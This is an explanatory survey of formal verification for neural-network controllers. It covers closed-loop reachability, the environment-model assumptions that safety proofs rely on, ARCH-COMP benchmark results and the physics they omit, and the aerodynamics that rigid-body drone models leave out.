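# Verifying neural-network controllers when the physical world is hard to model

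## What a safety proof for a neural controller says, and what it assumes

A neural controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings, or estimates computed from them, into control commands, such as a steering angle for a car or a thrust for each rotor of a drone. Engineers usually train it on recordings of a competent driver or pilot, or by trial and error in a simulator. This training sets the network's many numerical weights, so nobody chooses them individually. Testing such a controller means running it many times and watching for failures. Formal verification is an attempt to prove mathematically that the controlled machine meets a stated requirement, such as never touching an obstacle, in every situation of a described class, including those nobody has tried.

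A proof of this kind can only be about mathematical objects. The network already is one, since its weights are numbers in a file, but someone has to represent the car, road, camera, weather and nearby drivers with equations and sets. Much of the difficulty of applying a proof to a real vehicle comes from that representation.

### The closed loop and its vocabulary

Engineers call the physical thing under control the plant. Its motion usually takes the form

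x′ = f(x, u, w)

Here x is the state, the list of numbers that describes the plant at one moment, and x′ is the rate at which the state changes. The controller issues the command u. The disturbance w covers anything the equation does not otherwise describe, such as gusts or a slippery patch, and it usually has to stay within a stated range. The function f contains the equations of motion. For a car braking towards a wall, x is the distance to the wall and the speed, u is the brake command, and w might represent variation in road grip.

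The controller and the plant form a closed loop. Each command moves the vehicle, which changes the next sensor reading and so the next command. A proof about the network alone is therefore not enough to show that the vehicle is safe. A steering network whose output is never off by more than one degree may be harmless on a slow vehicle but cause growing oscillations in a fast one, because each error alters the input to the next decision.

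*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) models the loop in discrete time steps. From state x, the next state is x + (F(x) + Bu(x) + ε)δ, where F describes how the plant moves without control, B describes how the command u(x) acts on it, ε is any perturbation from an admissible set, and δ is the length of a time step. The paper defines the loop as safe if every run reaches a goal set within a fixed number of steps and no run is in an unsafe state at any step up to the last.

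Checking the second half requires the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can get into from a given set of starting states, under any disturbance the model allows. If that set contains no unsafe state, no run of the model is unsafe. Computing the set exactly is usually impossible. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) explain in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* that, for many kinds of system, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether the system can reach a given state. Tools instead compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. If this larger set stays clear of the wall, so does the true one. If it touches the wall, the check is inconclusive, because the states at the wall may all be unreachable.

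A method is sound if it never declares a system safe when the model allows an unsafe run. This guarantee covers only the model, so if the model uses the wrong vehicle mass, the proof may not hold for the real vehicle. A sound tool can also fail to reach an answer. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, presents a verifier that returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when its bounds are too loose to decide or it runs out of time.

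Falsification searches for one concrete run that breaks the requirement, rather than trying to prove that no such run exists. It can handle larger systems and needs fewer assumptions about them, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. However, a search that finds no violation does not prove that the requirement always holds.

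Many reachability results cover only a limited span of time. To get a guarantee with no time limit, one looks for an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it has entered. If an invariant contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the modelled vehicle stays safe forever. One way to find such a set is to use a barrier certificate, which Althoff and colleagues describe as a function of the state whose value cannot go from negative to positive during any run. If the function is negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, no run that begins at a starting state can reach an unsafe one.

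### Model and environment together satisfy a property

All these results share one logical form, which Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes as

E, M ⊨ P

A safety proof shows that a machine M satisfies a property P in an environment E. In Wing's example, M is a self-driving car, and E includes traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings. For a neural controller, it is more useful to let M be the network alone, since anyone can inspect its every weight, and to count the car's mechanics as part of E. The environment model is then the mathematical description of everything outside the controller that the proof relies on: the plant, sensors, surroundings and other people.

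E is a premise of the proof. Wing points out that whoever verifies M has to assume that E and P are correct, and may find along the way that one of them needs changing. If the real environment does something that E excludes, the proof is still valid but no longer applies. According to Althoff and colleagues, a result holds in reality only if the model captures all behaviours of the real system. Engineers can check a weaker condition, conformance, which requires the model to allow every recorded behaviour of the real system. Recordings cover only some conditions, so a model may include every lap that a test car drove in June and still exclude how the car behaves on frost.

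### A car that has to stop

A car travels at 20 metres per second, about 72 kilometres an hour, towards a fixed obstacle. Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, puts the typical braking distance of a modern car from that speed at 24 to 48 metres, depending on the road surface. With a delay τ between detecting the obstacle and braking, and a constant deceleration a afterwards, a car at speed v needs

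vτ + v²/2a

metres to stop. Suppose the engineers assume a deceleration of 8 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds. The car covers 2 metres before the brakes act and 25 metres while they do, 27 in all. A controller that brakes fully as soon as the obstacle is 30 metres away stops with 3 metres to spare, and a proof of this is a few lines of algebra.

On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car at only 4 m/s², and the computer and hydraulics might take half a second to respond. The car would then cover 10 metres before it began to slow and need another 50 to stop. The same controller still commands braking only when the obstacle is 30 metres away, so 20 metres remain when the brakes act, and the car hits the obstacle at 15.5 metres per second, or 56 kilometres an hour. The algebra is correct, but it describes a car with better grip and a faster computer.

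The obvious fix is to prove safety for the whole range, with any deceleration from 4 to 8 m/s² and any delay from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the worst combination needs 60 metres to stop, so the controller has to brake at 60. This proof holds on both dry and wet roads, but it requires the car to drive more slowly in ordinary conditions. Before a bend or the brow of a hill, where the driver can see only 30 metres of road, the car must slow to about 13.6 metres per second, compared with 21 on the dry-road figures. If the range also includes 1 m/s², a plausible figure for ice, braking alone takes 200 metres from 20 metres per second, and a car that meets the proof's conditions could rarely drive at that speed.

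A safety proof that assumes a single pair of numbers is easy to produce, but it stops applying when real conditions differ from those numbers. If the proof instead covers a range wide enough for every condition, it holds in any weather, but few people would want to ride in the resulting car. The engineer has to choose something between these extremes, and computation alone can't determine the choice because it depends on what roads are actually like.

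### Where the environment model can be wrong

Braking strength is a parameter, so the equation has the right form but one number in it is wrong. Established techniques can estimate a parameter's value or range from measurements. Seshia distinguishes uncertainty about parameters from two other kinds, which he considers much harder. When the uncertainty is about dynamics, engineers know which quantities matter but not the law by which they change. When it is about variables, they don't have a complete list of the quantities or of the other parties present.

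The stopping formula has an error of the second kind because it assumes constant deceleration, whereas real tyres can lock and brakes fade as they heat up. No single value of a can correct this, because the deceleration varies. The engineers can write better equations of motion or, if they know how large the discrepancy is, keep the simple ones and add a disturbance large enough to cover it.

Sensors require further assumptions, because the network receives their readings rather than the state itself. A range sensor that overstates the distance to the obstacle by 3 metres uses up the dry-road controller's entire margin. In a worked example, Seshia assumes for simplicity a lidar (a laser range scanner) that measures positions and speeds perfectly out to 300 metres, and he notes elsewhere in the paper that modelling such a sensor is a technical challenge in itself. Cameras are even harder to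 model, because no short formula relates a car's position to the millions of pixel values in an image of the road ahead. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats a formal check of an image-processing network inside its control loop as infeasible for this reason, and also because the network is complex and conditions in the environment are random.

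The proof also depends on which objects are around the car. Ideally, it would show that the car's distance to every object stays above zero. Seshia observes that nobody can guarantee this for objects nobody knows about, so he uses a weaker requirement that covers only the objects the sensors detect, and only for a short window of time. This replacement is legitimate if it implies the original requirement over that window. It does in his example, where the lidar covers the whole scene, but not on a street where a child stands behind a parked van. There, a car could satisfy the weaker requirement up to the moment of the accident. Other people pose a further problem because they move for their own reasons and partly in response to the car.

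A safety proof also rests on assumptions about timing and arithmetic. In the example, the car travelled 8 metres further during the half-second delay than it would have during a delay of a tenth of a second. Seshia assumes that sensor samples arrive every few milliseconds and that the control strategy executes instantaneously after each one. The step-by-step definition that Akinwande and colleagues use tests for unsafe states only at the steps. With steps of a tenth of a second, a car at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres between tests, enough to pass through a thin barrier undetected.

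Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounded result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that bounds on a network's ideal, full-precision output do not necessarily hold for the output the deployed network produces on its actual hardware. They built networks that detect features of the deployment environment, such as the order and precision of the operations, and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Because these networks were built to deceive, the experiment does not estimate how often rounding would cause problems in a controller trained without that aim. A safety proof should still list the deployment hardware among its assumptions.

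### A set, a distribution or an opponent

When engineers do not know the disturbance w, they most commonly assume that it stays within a bounded set W. The proof must then hold for every value in W, at any time and in any order. The modeller needs only the limits of w, not its statistics, but the result ignores likelihood, so a once-in-a-century gust counts as much as a breeze. Unless the modeller adds further constraints, the proof must also cover disturbances that jump around within W from one instant to the next, such as a road that is icy, dry and icy again within a metre. If the real disturbance leaves W even slightly, the guarantee no longer applies, although the vehicle may well be fine.

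A probability distribution over disturbances can distinguish a common breeze from a rare gust. The proof then establishes that the system is safe with probability at least p. Manganaris and colleagues regard this kind of guarantee as particularly suitable for unstructured settings, where full certainty about future events is almost never achievable. It also lets designers choose how much risk to accept in exchange for performance. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes a probabilistic shield, a program that computes the probability of staying within the safety requirement for each action and blocks the action if that probability falls below a threshold. Lowering the threshold allows riskier actions.

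The drawback is that somebody has to supply the distribution, and data are scarcest for rare events, which matter most for safety. Small probabilities of failure also add up over time. A controller with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through each minute without a violation has about a 55 per cent chance of getting through ten hours, if the minutes are independent. Manganaris and colleagues concede that probabilistic methods combined with checks during operation may give guarantees only for short durations, but still consider them the most feasible approach to long tasks in realistic, uncertain environments.

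The third possibility is to treat the environment as an adversary that picks w to cause a crash while the controller picks u to prevent it. For a fixed controller, this adds nothing to assuming a bounded set W, since a proof for every w in W already covers the adversary's choice. It matters when the engineers are still choosing the controller, or want to know from which states some controller could prevent a crash. Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023) study this contest between commands and disturbances in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*. Depending on which side has the advantage, the computation yields either all states from which a controller can steer into a target or, as is needed when the target is a crash, all states from which the system cannot avoid entering it.

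In settings with finitely many states and actions, Könighofer and colleagues describe the same idea as a safety game. Solving the game gives a shield that permits every action from which the agent can still avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield is attractive because it blocks actions only when necessary, but building it requires a model of all the environment's safety-relevant behaviour, so the modelling problem remains.

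Solving these games also takes a lot of computation. A popular method for games in continuous space solves Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equations on a grid laid over the state space, and Wetzlinger and Althoff note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With a hundred grid points per variable, a car described by distance and speed needs ten thousand cells, and a model with six variables needs a trillion. Another objection is that most road users are not trying to cause a collision, and a controller that assumes they are will be too cautious.

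Some methods combine set-based and probabilistic assumptions. *Counter-Example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior* (Chen et al., 2019) learns from data a bound that contains the environment's behaviour with high probability, then verifies against it as if it were an ordinary set. When verification fails, the algorithm uses the counterexamples to refine the bound. The paper tests this method on a toy system of several robots and on a lane change, for which it uses recordings of real human driving. The final guarantee depends on the bound containing the environment's real behaviour, which is highly probable but not certain, though the bound is at least based on observation.

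### Why the environment resists modelling

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) puts environment modelling first among five challenges in applying formal methods to systems with learned components. The paper starts with cases where formal verification has done well, such as device drivers and the protocols that keep a processor's memory caches consistent. In these cases, the interface between system and environment is well defined. A driver receives only certain calls and signals, so an engineer can allow the environment any behaviour within that interface and still prove something useful.

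An autonomous vehicle in rush-hour traffic has no such interface. They argue that it may be impossible even to define all the environmental variables that matter, let alone model all the environment's possible behaviours. This objection is stronger than the one about the wet road, because an engineer who knows that grip varies can widen its range in the model but can't do the same for a variable that nobody has thought to include.

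Their second point concerns how to model people. Researchers have modelled human drivers as processes that may do anything within limits or as random processes, and have also inferred drivers' goals from recorded behaviour. The accuracy of this last approach depends on the amount and quality of the data and on which features of the situation the designer encoded. Seshia and colleagues ask that learned models of people include the uncertainty in what they have learned, for instance as ranges of transition probabilities instead of single values, so that the verification has to account for it.

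The third point is the one that causes trouble in practice. The traditional way to handle ignorance about the environment is to make its model more permissive, but for an autonomous vehicle Seshia and colleagues expect this to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless. Suppose the model allows a neighbouring car to accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction. After three seconds, that car could be anywhere within 36 metres of where its present velocity would have taken it. On a busy road these discs cover every lane, so the verifier finds a collision for any controller, and its reports give the engineer no information about the network. A better tool with tighter bounds removes false alarms caused by over-approximation, but these collisions are genuine runs of the model, so only changing the model will remove them.

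So the engineer restricts the model by assuming that neighbouring cars stay in their lanes and that nobody brakes harder than a certain limit. Each restriction removes some alarms but adds an assumption that the world may violate. Akinwande and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that even the best current solvers cannot handle networks as large, or equations of motion as nonlinear, as those of real autonomous vehicles. This gives engineers another reason to choose a short equation with few variables, regardless of how accurate it is.

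Seshia and colleagues propose analysing the system to find the assumptions under which it is safe, preferably the weakest that suffice, and then checking during operation whether they hold, instead of trying to describe the whole environment in advance. Seshia works this out for a car passing a line of slower cars, any of which might pull out. The proof assumes only that the cars near enough to matter do not move sideways faster than a certain speed. The passing car can estimate that speed from a few successive sensor samples, but it could hardly verify a full theory of the other drivers' intentions. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* applies the same approach to perception. It automatically derives what the rest of the system needs from the image-processing network. A program called a runtime monitor then checks the network's outputs during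 operation to see whether the proof's assumptions still hold.

Not every assumption can be usefully checked while the vehicle is driving. Seshia requires that the check be easy and that the assumption fail well before the safety property does, so that the vehicle has time to switch to a more cautious mode. The assumption that cars in the next lane will stay there meets the second requirement fairly well, because sideways movement is visible before a collision. Road grip is harder to check in time, because the most direct evidence of how hard a car can brake comes from braking hard. If the controller waits to brake until the obstacle is 30 metres away, it gets that evidence when the car can no longer stop.

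## The standard benchmarks and the physics they leave out

Researchers who build verification tools for neural controllers compare them on shared problems every year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition that deliberately produces no ranking. It is part of a workshop called Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH). *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round for neural-network control, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. Each benchmark consists of equations of motion, one or more trained networks, a set of starting states and a requirement. The entrants take the equations as given, so the results show how well the tools compute, while the proofs' assumptions about the physics are found in the equations.

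### One control period, step by step

The benchmarks use a timing scheme called sample and hold. The controller reads the state, computes a command, and holds that command constant for a fixed control period, often a tenth of a second, before reading the state again. Tools such as CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, build the reachable set one period at a time.

It begins with the set of states the plant may be in when the controller takes a reading, and bounds the commands the network could issue from them. A network alternates between weighted sums, which are easy to bound, and simple nonlinear functions, which are harder. A common one, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If its input z can be anything from −1 to 3, the tool encloses the bent curve between two straight lines. The upper one is ¾(z + 1), which is exact at both ends of the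 range but gives 0.75 at z = 0, where the true value is 0. Chaining such lines through all the layers gives two linear functions that enclose the command for every state x in the set:

W₁x + b₁ ≤ u(x) ≤ W₂x + b₂

Next the tool bounds the plant's motion. The command stays constant during the period, so the tool has to solve a differential equation for a whole set of starting states. CROWN-Reach uses a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in the starting state and time plus an interval wide enough to contain the polynomial's error. The resulting bounds cover every instant of the period, including between readings.

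The tool then has to combine the two results without losing the connection between them. Suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1 and the network returns the command u = −x. The sum x + u is then always zero, but a tool that keeps only the range of u, which is also −1 to 1, has to allow for any sum from −2 to 2. CROWN-Reach avoids much of this loss by substituting the linear bounds into the Taylor model symbolically, which keeps each command tied to the state that produced it.

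The set at the end of one period is the starting set for the next. If the set grows too large to prove the requirement, the tool divides the original starting set into smaller boxes and repeats the calculation for each, because a straight line fits a curve better over a short range. CROWN-Reach needed 640 boxes for one network in a robot-navigation benchmark. It needed 1,024 for the quadrotor, and that computation took 58 minutes.

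CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, passes polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved boundaries, through both the network and the plant. It first attempts falsification by simulating random runs. If a run breaks the requirement, CORA recomputes it with sets, because an ordinary simulation is not sound. JuliaReach combines Taylor models for the plant with flat-sided zonotopes for the network. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates its command continuously rather than using sample and hold.

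### Why the errors accumulate

Each control period adds excess to the computed set, from the gap between the lines and the curve, the interval around the polynomial, and the limited shapes the tool can represent. In the next period, the tool treats that excess as states the plant might occupy and adds more. The computed set can therefore grow even when a good controller is bringing the true states closer together. On a spacecraft-docking benchmark, CORA's simulations look stable while its reachable set explodes.

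TORA, a benchmark in which a rotating arm steadies a cart on a spring, shows how much the shape of the set matters. Its equations are

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃, x₃′ = x₄, x₄′ = u

where x₁ and x₂ are the cart's position and velocity, and x₃ and x₄ the arm's angle and rate of turn. Without the arm's small push, position and velocity go round a circle at one radian per second, so a square of starting states 0.1 wide rotates without changing size. Now suppose a tool can store only upright boxes. After each one-second control period, it has to draw a new upright box around the tilted square, and each box is 1.38 times as wide as the one before. After 20 seconds the box is about 64 wide, and the benchmark allows 4. Specialists call this wrapping error. Zonotopes and polynomials reduce it because they can tilt or bend with the motion, but JuliaReach still had to split this benchmark's starting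 set into 240 boxes for one of its three networks.

### What the tools solved in 2026

| Benchmark | What the network controls | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Acceleration of a car behind a braking car | All four tools verified it |
| TORA | Arm that steadies a cart on a spring | Three tools verified all three networks; immrax verified two |
| Unicycle | Steering and speed of a simple car | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified it |
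| VerticalCAS | Climb and descent advice to a pilot | Verified or falsified, depending on the initial descent rate and the pilot |
| Single pendulum | Torque on an upright pendulum | Three tools verified it; immrax found a violation |
| Double pendulum | Torques on two linked pendulums | Two tools verified one network; three falsified the other |
| Airplane | Forces and moments on an aircraft | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach falsified it |
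| Attitude control | Torques that turn a rigid body | Three tools verified it; immrax's entry is contradictory |
| Quadrotor | Height of a hovering drone | CORA and CROWN-Reach verified it |
| Navigation | Robot driving round an obstacle | Two tools verified both networks; all four verified the robustly trained one |
| Spacecraft docking | Thrust during an approach | No tool solved it |
| Cart-pole | Cart that balances a pole | CORA verified it for a smaller starting set only |

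Ten of the 12 benchmarks have an answer from at least one tool. In the docking benchmark, the permitted speed falls as the spacecraft gets closer, and Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear requirement for the tools' failures. JuliaReach can prove that the controller meets the requirement if the range of starting velocities is half as wide. The cart-pole controller acts 50 times a second, so analysing a ten-second run means going through the network and the plant 500 times, adding error each time. CORA succeeded when the starting set was shrunk to 40 per cent of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3 per cent of its volume.

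Complicated physics does not explain either failure. The docking equations are linear, and CORA verified the quadrotor, with 12 state variables, in 33 seconds.

The list of solved problems barely changed between 2024 and 2026. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives results for the same 12 benchmarks on the same hardware as the 2026 round. A fifth tool, NNV, took part in 2025 but solved nothing that the others could not. The four returning tools reached essentially the same verdicts in 2026. The most notable change was that JuliaReach became faster after its developers reworked its Taylor-model libraries. It took 14 minutes instead of 40 on the double pendulum and 66 seconds instead of 232 on the hardest TORA network. The 2024 round also used these 12 benchmarks, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues count only one additional verified instance between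 2024 and 2025.

Akinwande and colleagues address the accumulation of error with an algorithm called CLIPPER, which puts linear bounds on both the equations of motion and the network and represents all the time steps as one large graph. It first encloses the possible states in an upright box at each step, computed from the previous box. Where that is too crude, it bounds a later state as a function of the starting state, which preserves relationships between states that the boxes discard. If the bounds are still too loose, it uses branch and bound to split either the input range of a single neuron or the range of a state at some intermediate step. In a test on two benchmarks with 96 pieces each, splitting at intermediate steps gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start.

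On 12 problem instances from nine ARCH-COMP systems, CLIPPER certified the requirement in six and computed reachable sets in four more where sampling indicated that the requirement fails. CORA, the next best tool, handled eight in total. CLIPPER could not solve the quadrotor or the docking problem, and it was slower than CORA on the unicycle and the navigation robot. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping error is the likely reason, since these vehicles turn and CLIPPER stores its sets as axis-aligned boxes.

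### Reading the equations

TORA's cart moves on a frictionless surface. Its spring has a stiffness of exactly 1, its motor delivers exactly the acceleration the network commands, and the equations contain no disturbance. The proof therefore covers only zero friction, which no real cart has. Leaving out friction doesn't necessarily make the task easier, though, since friction usually damps a swing.

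The unicycle, a car reduced to position, heading and speed, does have a disturbance:

x₁′ = x₄ cos x₃, x₂′ = x₄ sin x₃, x₃′ = u₂, x₄′ = u₁ + w, with |w| ≤ 0.0001

If the units are metres and seconds, the largest disturbance w is about the acceleration that gravity gives a freely rolling car on a road that drops one centimetre per kilometre. Over the benchmark's ten seconds, it would move the car 5 millimetres if left uncorrected. The model also leaves out tyre slip, since the heading always changes at exactly the commanded rate. JuliaReach treats w as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that varies during the run, even within this range.

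In adaptive cruise control, the network sets the acceleration of a car that follows another. Both cars obey

a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

where a is the actual acceleration, c the commanded one and v the speed. The first two terms make the car take about half a second to respond, which is more realistic than an instant response, and the last is air drag. The lead car, which starts at about 32 metres per second, receives the fixed command c = −2 and brakes gently. The follower starts 79 to 100 metres behind at about 30 metres per second. For five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds' worth of travel, about 52 metres at the initial speed.

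A following car that held its speed whatever the lead car did would pass this test. In the worst case, its gap after five seconds would be about 67 metres, and it would first break the rule between the sixth and seventh seconds, after the benchmark has ended. The proof therefore rules out a network that speeds up too much, but it gives no evidence that the network brakes when it should. If the lead car braked at 8 m/s², the dry-road figure in the earlier stopping example, the same following car would be less than 10 metres behind after five seconds, so it would have to slow down to pass the test. The highway case addresses the harder question of what counts as a safe following distance on a motorway.

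### Two aircraft and an obedient pilot

VerticalCAS is a neural-network version of part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Once a second, it advises the pilot of one aircraft, the ownship, to climb, descend or do neither, to avoid a second aircraft, the intruder. It uses nine small networks, and the previous advice determines which one runs next. The ownship keeps a constant horizontal speed and the intruder flies a constant horizontal path, so the model excludes an intruder that climbs or descends.

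The benchmark assumes that the pilot always obeys. When advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more, the pilot accelerates upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and stops accelerating on reaching the advised rate. After a stronger warning, the only possible acceleration is g/3. The pilot cannot hesitate for two seconds, misread the display or follow a conflicting instruction from the ground. Sasaki and colleagues print the advised rates in feet per second, but 1,500 feet per second is faster than sound, and the rest of the benchmark's numbers fit feet per minute.

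The requirement should hold for every sequence of accelerations the pilot might choose. With three options a second for ten seconds, there can be 59,049 sequences. The tools simplify the problem by assuming that the pilot always chooses the middle option, or always the one that brings the aircraft closest together. A violation under either rule disproves the full requirement, but finding none does not prove it, because a different choice by the pilot may lead to different advice later.

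The ownship starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder, descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second, and must stay more than 100 feet from it vertically. The tools found no violation at the slowest descent. At 22.5 feet per second, the networks passed with the middle choice but failed with the worst one, and at the two fastest rates they failed with both.

No network could have avoided those last failures. At an initial descent rate of 28.5 feet per second, even a pilot who immediately pulls up at g/3 loses at least 35 feet in two seconds and ends up less than 100 feet above the intruder. At 25.5 feet per second, the same manoeuvre from 129 feet ends about half a foot short of the 100-foot limit. A failure is also not in itself a near-collision, because the benchmark checks only vertical separation, and only during the first ten seconds of an encounter that begins 25 seconds before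 the aircraft lose their horizontal separation.

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) model ACAS Xu, a horizontal counterpart for drones. Its 45 networks occupy about 3 megabytes, replace lookup tables of more than 2 gigabytes, and advise turns of up to 3 degrees per second. The intruder again keeps its heading and speed. Clavière and colleagues call this a degraded mode, in which the intruder takes no avoiding action, but an intruder that turns the wrong way could be more dangerous than one that flies straight.

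The paper's model accounts for computing time more carefully than many such models do, since a command takes effect one period after the reading it is based on. However, the aircraft responds to the command instantly, an assumption the paper describes as common but not quite realistic. At the assumed speed of 700 feet per second, a level turn at 3 degrees per second requires a bank of nearly 50 degrees, yet the modelled aircraft goes from straight flight to that turn instantly.

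### When timing changes the verdict

In the single-pendulum benchmark, the result depends on how often the network is assumed to update its command. The pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all prove that it does when the network updates the command every 0.05 seconds. When the updates are continuous, immrax finds a run that has not entered the permitted range by 0.5 seconds.

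Akinwande and colleagues follow the organisers' recipe for a discrete-time version and use a third model, built from the time steps described earlier, which are known as forward Euler steps. Their sampling indicates that the requirement fails in this model too. All three models have the same network, gravity, mass and length. Attitude control may be a second case of this kind, but both years' reports list immrax's result as falsified in the table and describe it as verified in the text.

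Approximating a plant's equations with Euler steps can change its behavior considerably. Akinwande and colleagues print a one-second step for the first TORA network. With that step, the cart's swing grows by a factor of about 1.4 at every step, whereas the real equations keep it nearly constant. It follows algebraically that the cart is beyond −2.1 at the third step, whatever the network does, which violates the requirement to stay within ±2. Yet they report that five tools certified this instance. Either the experiments used a shorter step than the printed one or the entry is wrong.

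### What the simplification buys

A good reason to keep benchmarks simple is that everyone can run the same equations on the same machine, so a difference in results comes from the tool or the network. The navigation benchmark compares two networks on an identical robot, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on whole sets of states at a time. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. This is evidence that training affects how easily a tool can verify a controller, and it would be hard to obtain if each team had modelled its own robot. The disagreement over the pendulum was also discovered because several tools attempted the same problem.

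Failure on these problems is also informative, because a tool that cannot handle a docking spacecraft with linear equations is unlikely to manage one with leaking thrusters and a drifting camera. Success is much weaker evidence about real vehicles. Apart from the pilot's choices in VerticalCAS, the unicycle's disturbance of 0.0001 is the only one in the 12 benchmarks. Every network receives the exact state instead of a sensor reading, and none has more than a thousand neurons. The airplane's mass, moments of inertia and gravity all equal 1, and its network directly commands forces and moments that already include the aerodynamics.

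Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks, richer plant dynamics and harder requirements in future rounds. Richer dynamics would help, but more detailed equations can be just as wrong about a particular vehicle. A more direct test would be to widen the disturbance in the existing benchmarks until each tool fails, for example by raising the unicycle's bound from 0.0001 to 0.001, then to 0.01. The results would remain comparable from year to year, and an engineer who had measured a real car's deviation from its model could see whether any tool can handle an error of that size.

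## Drones: what happens when the aerodynamics are realistic

A quadrotor is a drone with four propellers. Verification benchmarks usually treat it as a rigid body that its propellers push and gravity pulls down. In two dimensions, with one propeller on each side, the equations are

y″ = −(u₁ + u₂) sin θ / m, z″ = (u₁ + u₂) cos θ / m − g, θ″ = l(u₂ − u₁) / I

where y and z are the horizontal and vertical position, θ is the tilt, and two primes mark an acceleration. The commands u₁ and u₂ are the two thrusts, m is the mass, l is the length of each arm, and I is the moment of inertia, which measures how strongly the body resists turning. To move sideways, the drone tilts so that part of its thrust points sideways.

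Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, verify a neural controller for these equations with a mass of 2 kilograms and a small wind term. They let thrust range from −7.19 to 26.81 newtons, so the modelled propellers can pull the drone downwards, which propellers that spin only one way cannot do. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses an even simpler model, which it calls the standard six-dimensional quadrotor benchmark. Its equations are linear, and the network chooses the tilt directly, so the modelled drone turns instantly.

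### What the rigid-body equations leave out

The most obvious omission is air drag. A common formula makes it proportional to velocity, with a different coefficient for each axis of the drone. The model of a racing drone in *MonoRace* (2026) needed additional terms for the square of the speed, the angle of the airflow, and the ratio of flight speed to propeller speed, so drag depends on propeller speed as well as flight speed. Fluid simulations can model the turbulence, but *Data-Driven MPC for Quadrotors* (2021) notes that they take hours on a computing cluster, while a flight controller needs an answer many times a second. Omitting drag matters little at walking pace, but aerodynamic disturbances become prominent in wind tunnels at about 5 metres per second, according to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Distributional Representation for Trustworthy Quadrotor UAV Tracking Control*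 (2023).

When a drone flies close to a surface, the air its rotors push down cannot escape freely, which gives the drone extra lift. This ground effect depends on the drone's height and tilt and on the shape of whatever is below it. In an experiment for *Real-time Neural-MPC* (2022), a quadrotor repeatedly flew over a table with about 2 centimetres of clearance. When its model accounted for the table's height, its altitude error near the table fell by 72 per cent.

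Each propeller may also spin in air that another has set swirling, and the airflow pattern changes with the direction of flight. A second drone adds its own wake, and modelling that wake requires the positions and thrusts of both aircraft.

Motor lag follows a simple formula, Ω′ = (Ω* − Ω)/k, where Ω is the motor's speed, Ω* is its target speed and k is a constant that engineers can measure. The target speed is harder to determine. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) point out in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* that the electronics on their racing drone do not regulate motor speed, so the same command turns the propellers more slowly when the battery voltage drops. The voltage depends on how much power the motors draw, which rises with the cube of their speed. The lift from a given command therefore depends on how the drone has been flying.

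An ordinary quadrotor does not measure the wind, which also varies from place to place. A limit on wind speed does not set a fixed limit on the force the wind adds, because that force also depends on the drone's own speed. If drag grows with the square of airspeed, a 3-metre-per-second headwind adds 9 units of drag to a hovering drone, but 69 units (13² − 10²) to one flying into it at 10 metres per second.

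Even the quantities in the rigid-body equations take some effort to measure. To find the moments of inertia, the MonoRace team removed the propellers, threw the drone spinning into the air and used the gyroscope readings to work out how the moments differed between axes.

### A drone shaped like a seed

The seeds of the Javan cucumber, *Alsomitra macrocarpa*, weigh about 314 milligrams but glide down about as slowly as a dandelion seed of 0.6 milligrams. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) try to verify a controller for a drone shaped like these seeds, which might one day carry weather or pollution sensors. Their simulated drone is a plate 7 centimetres long that weighs 0.3 grams and has no propeller. It steers by moving its centre of mass along the plate, over a range of less than a millimetre.

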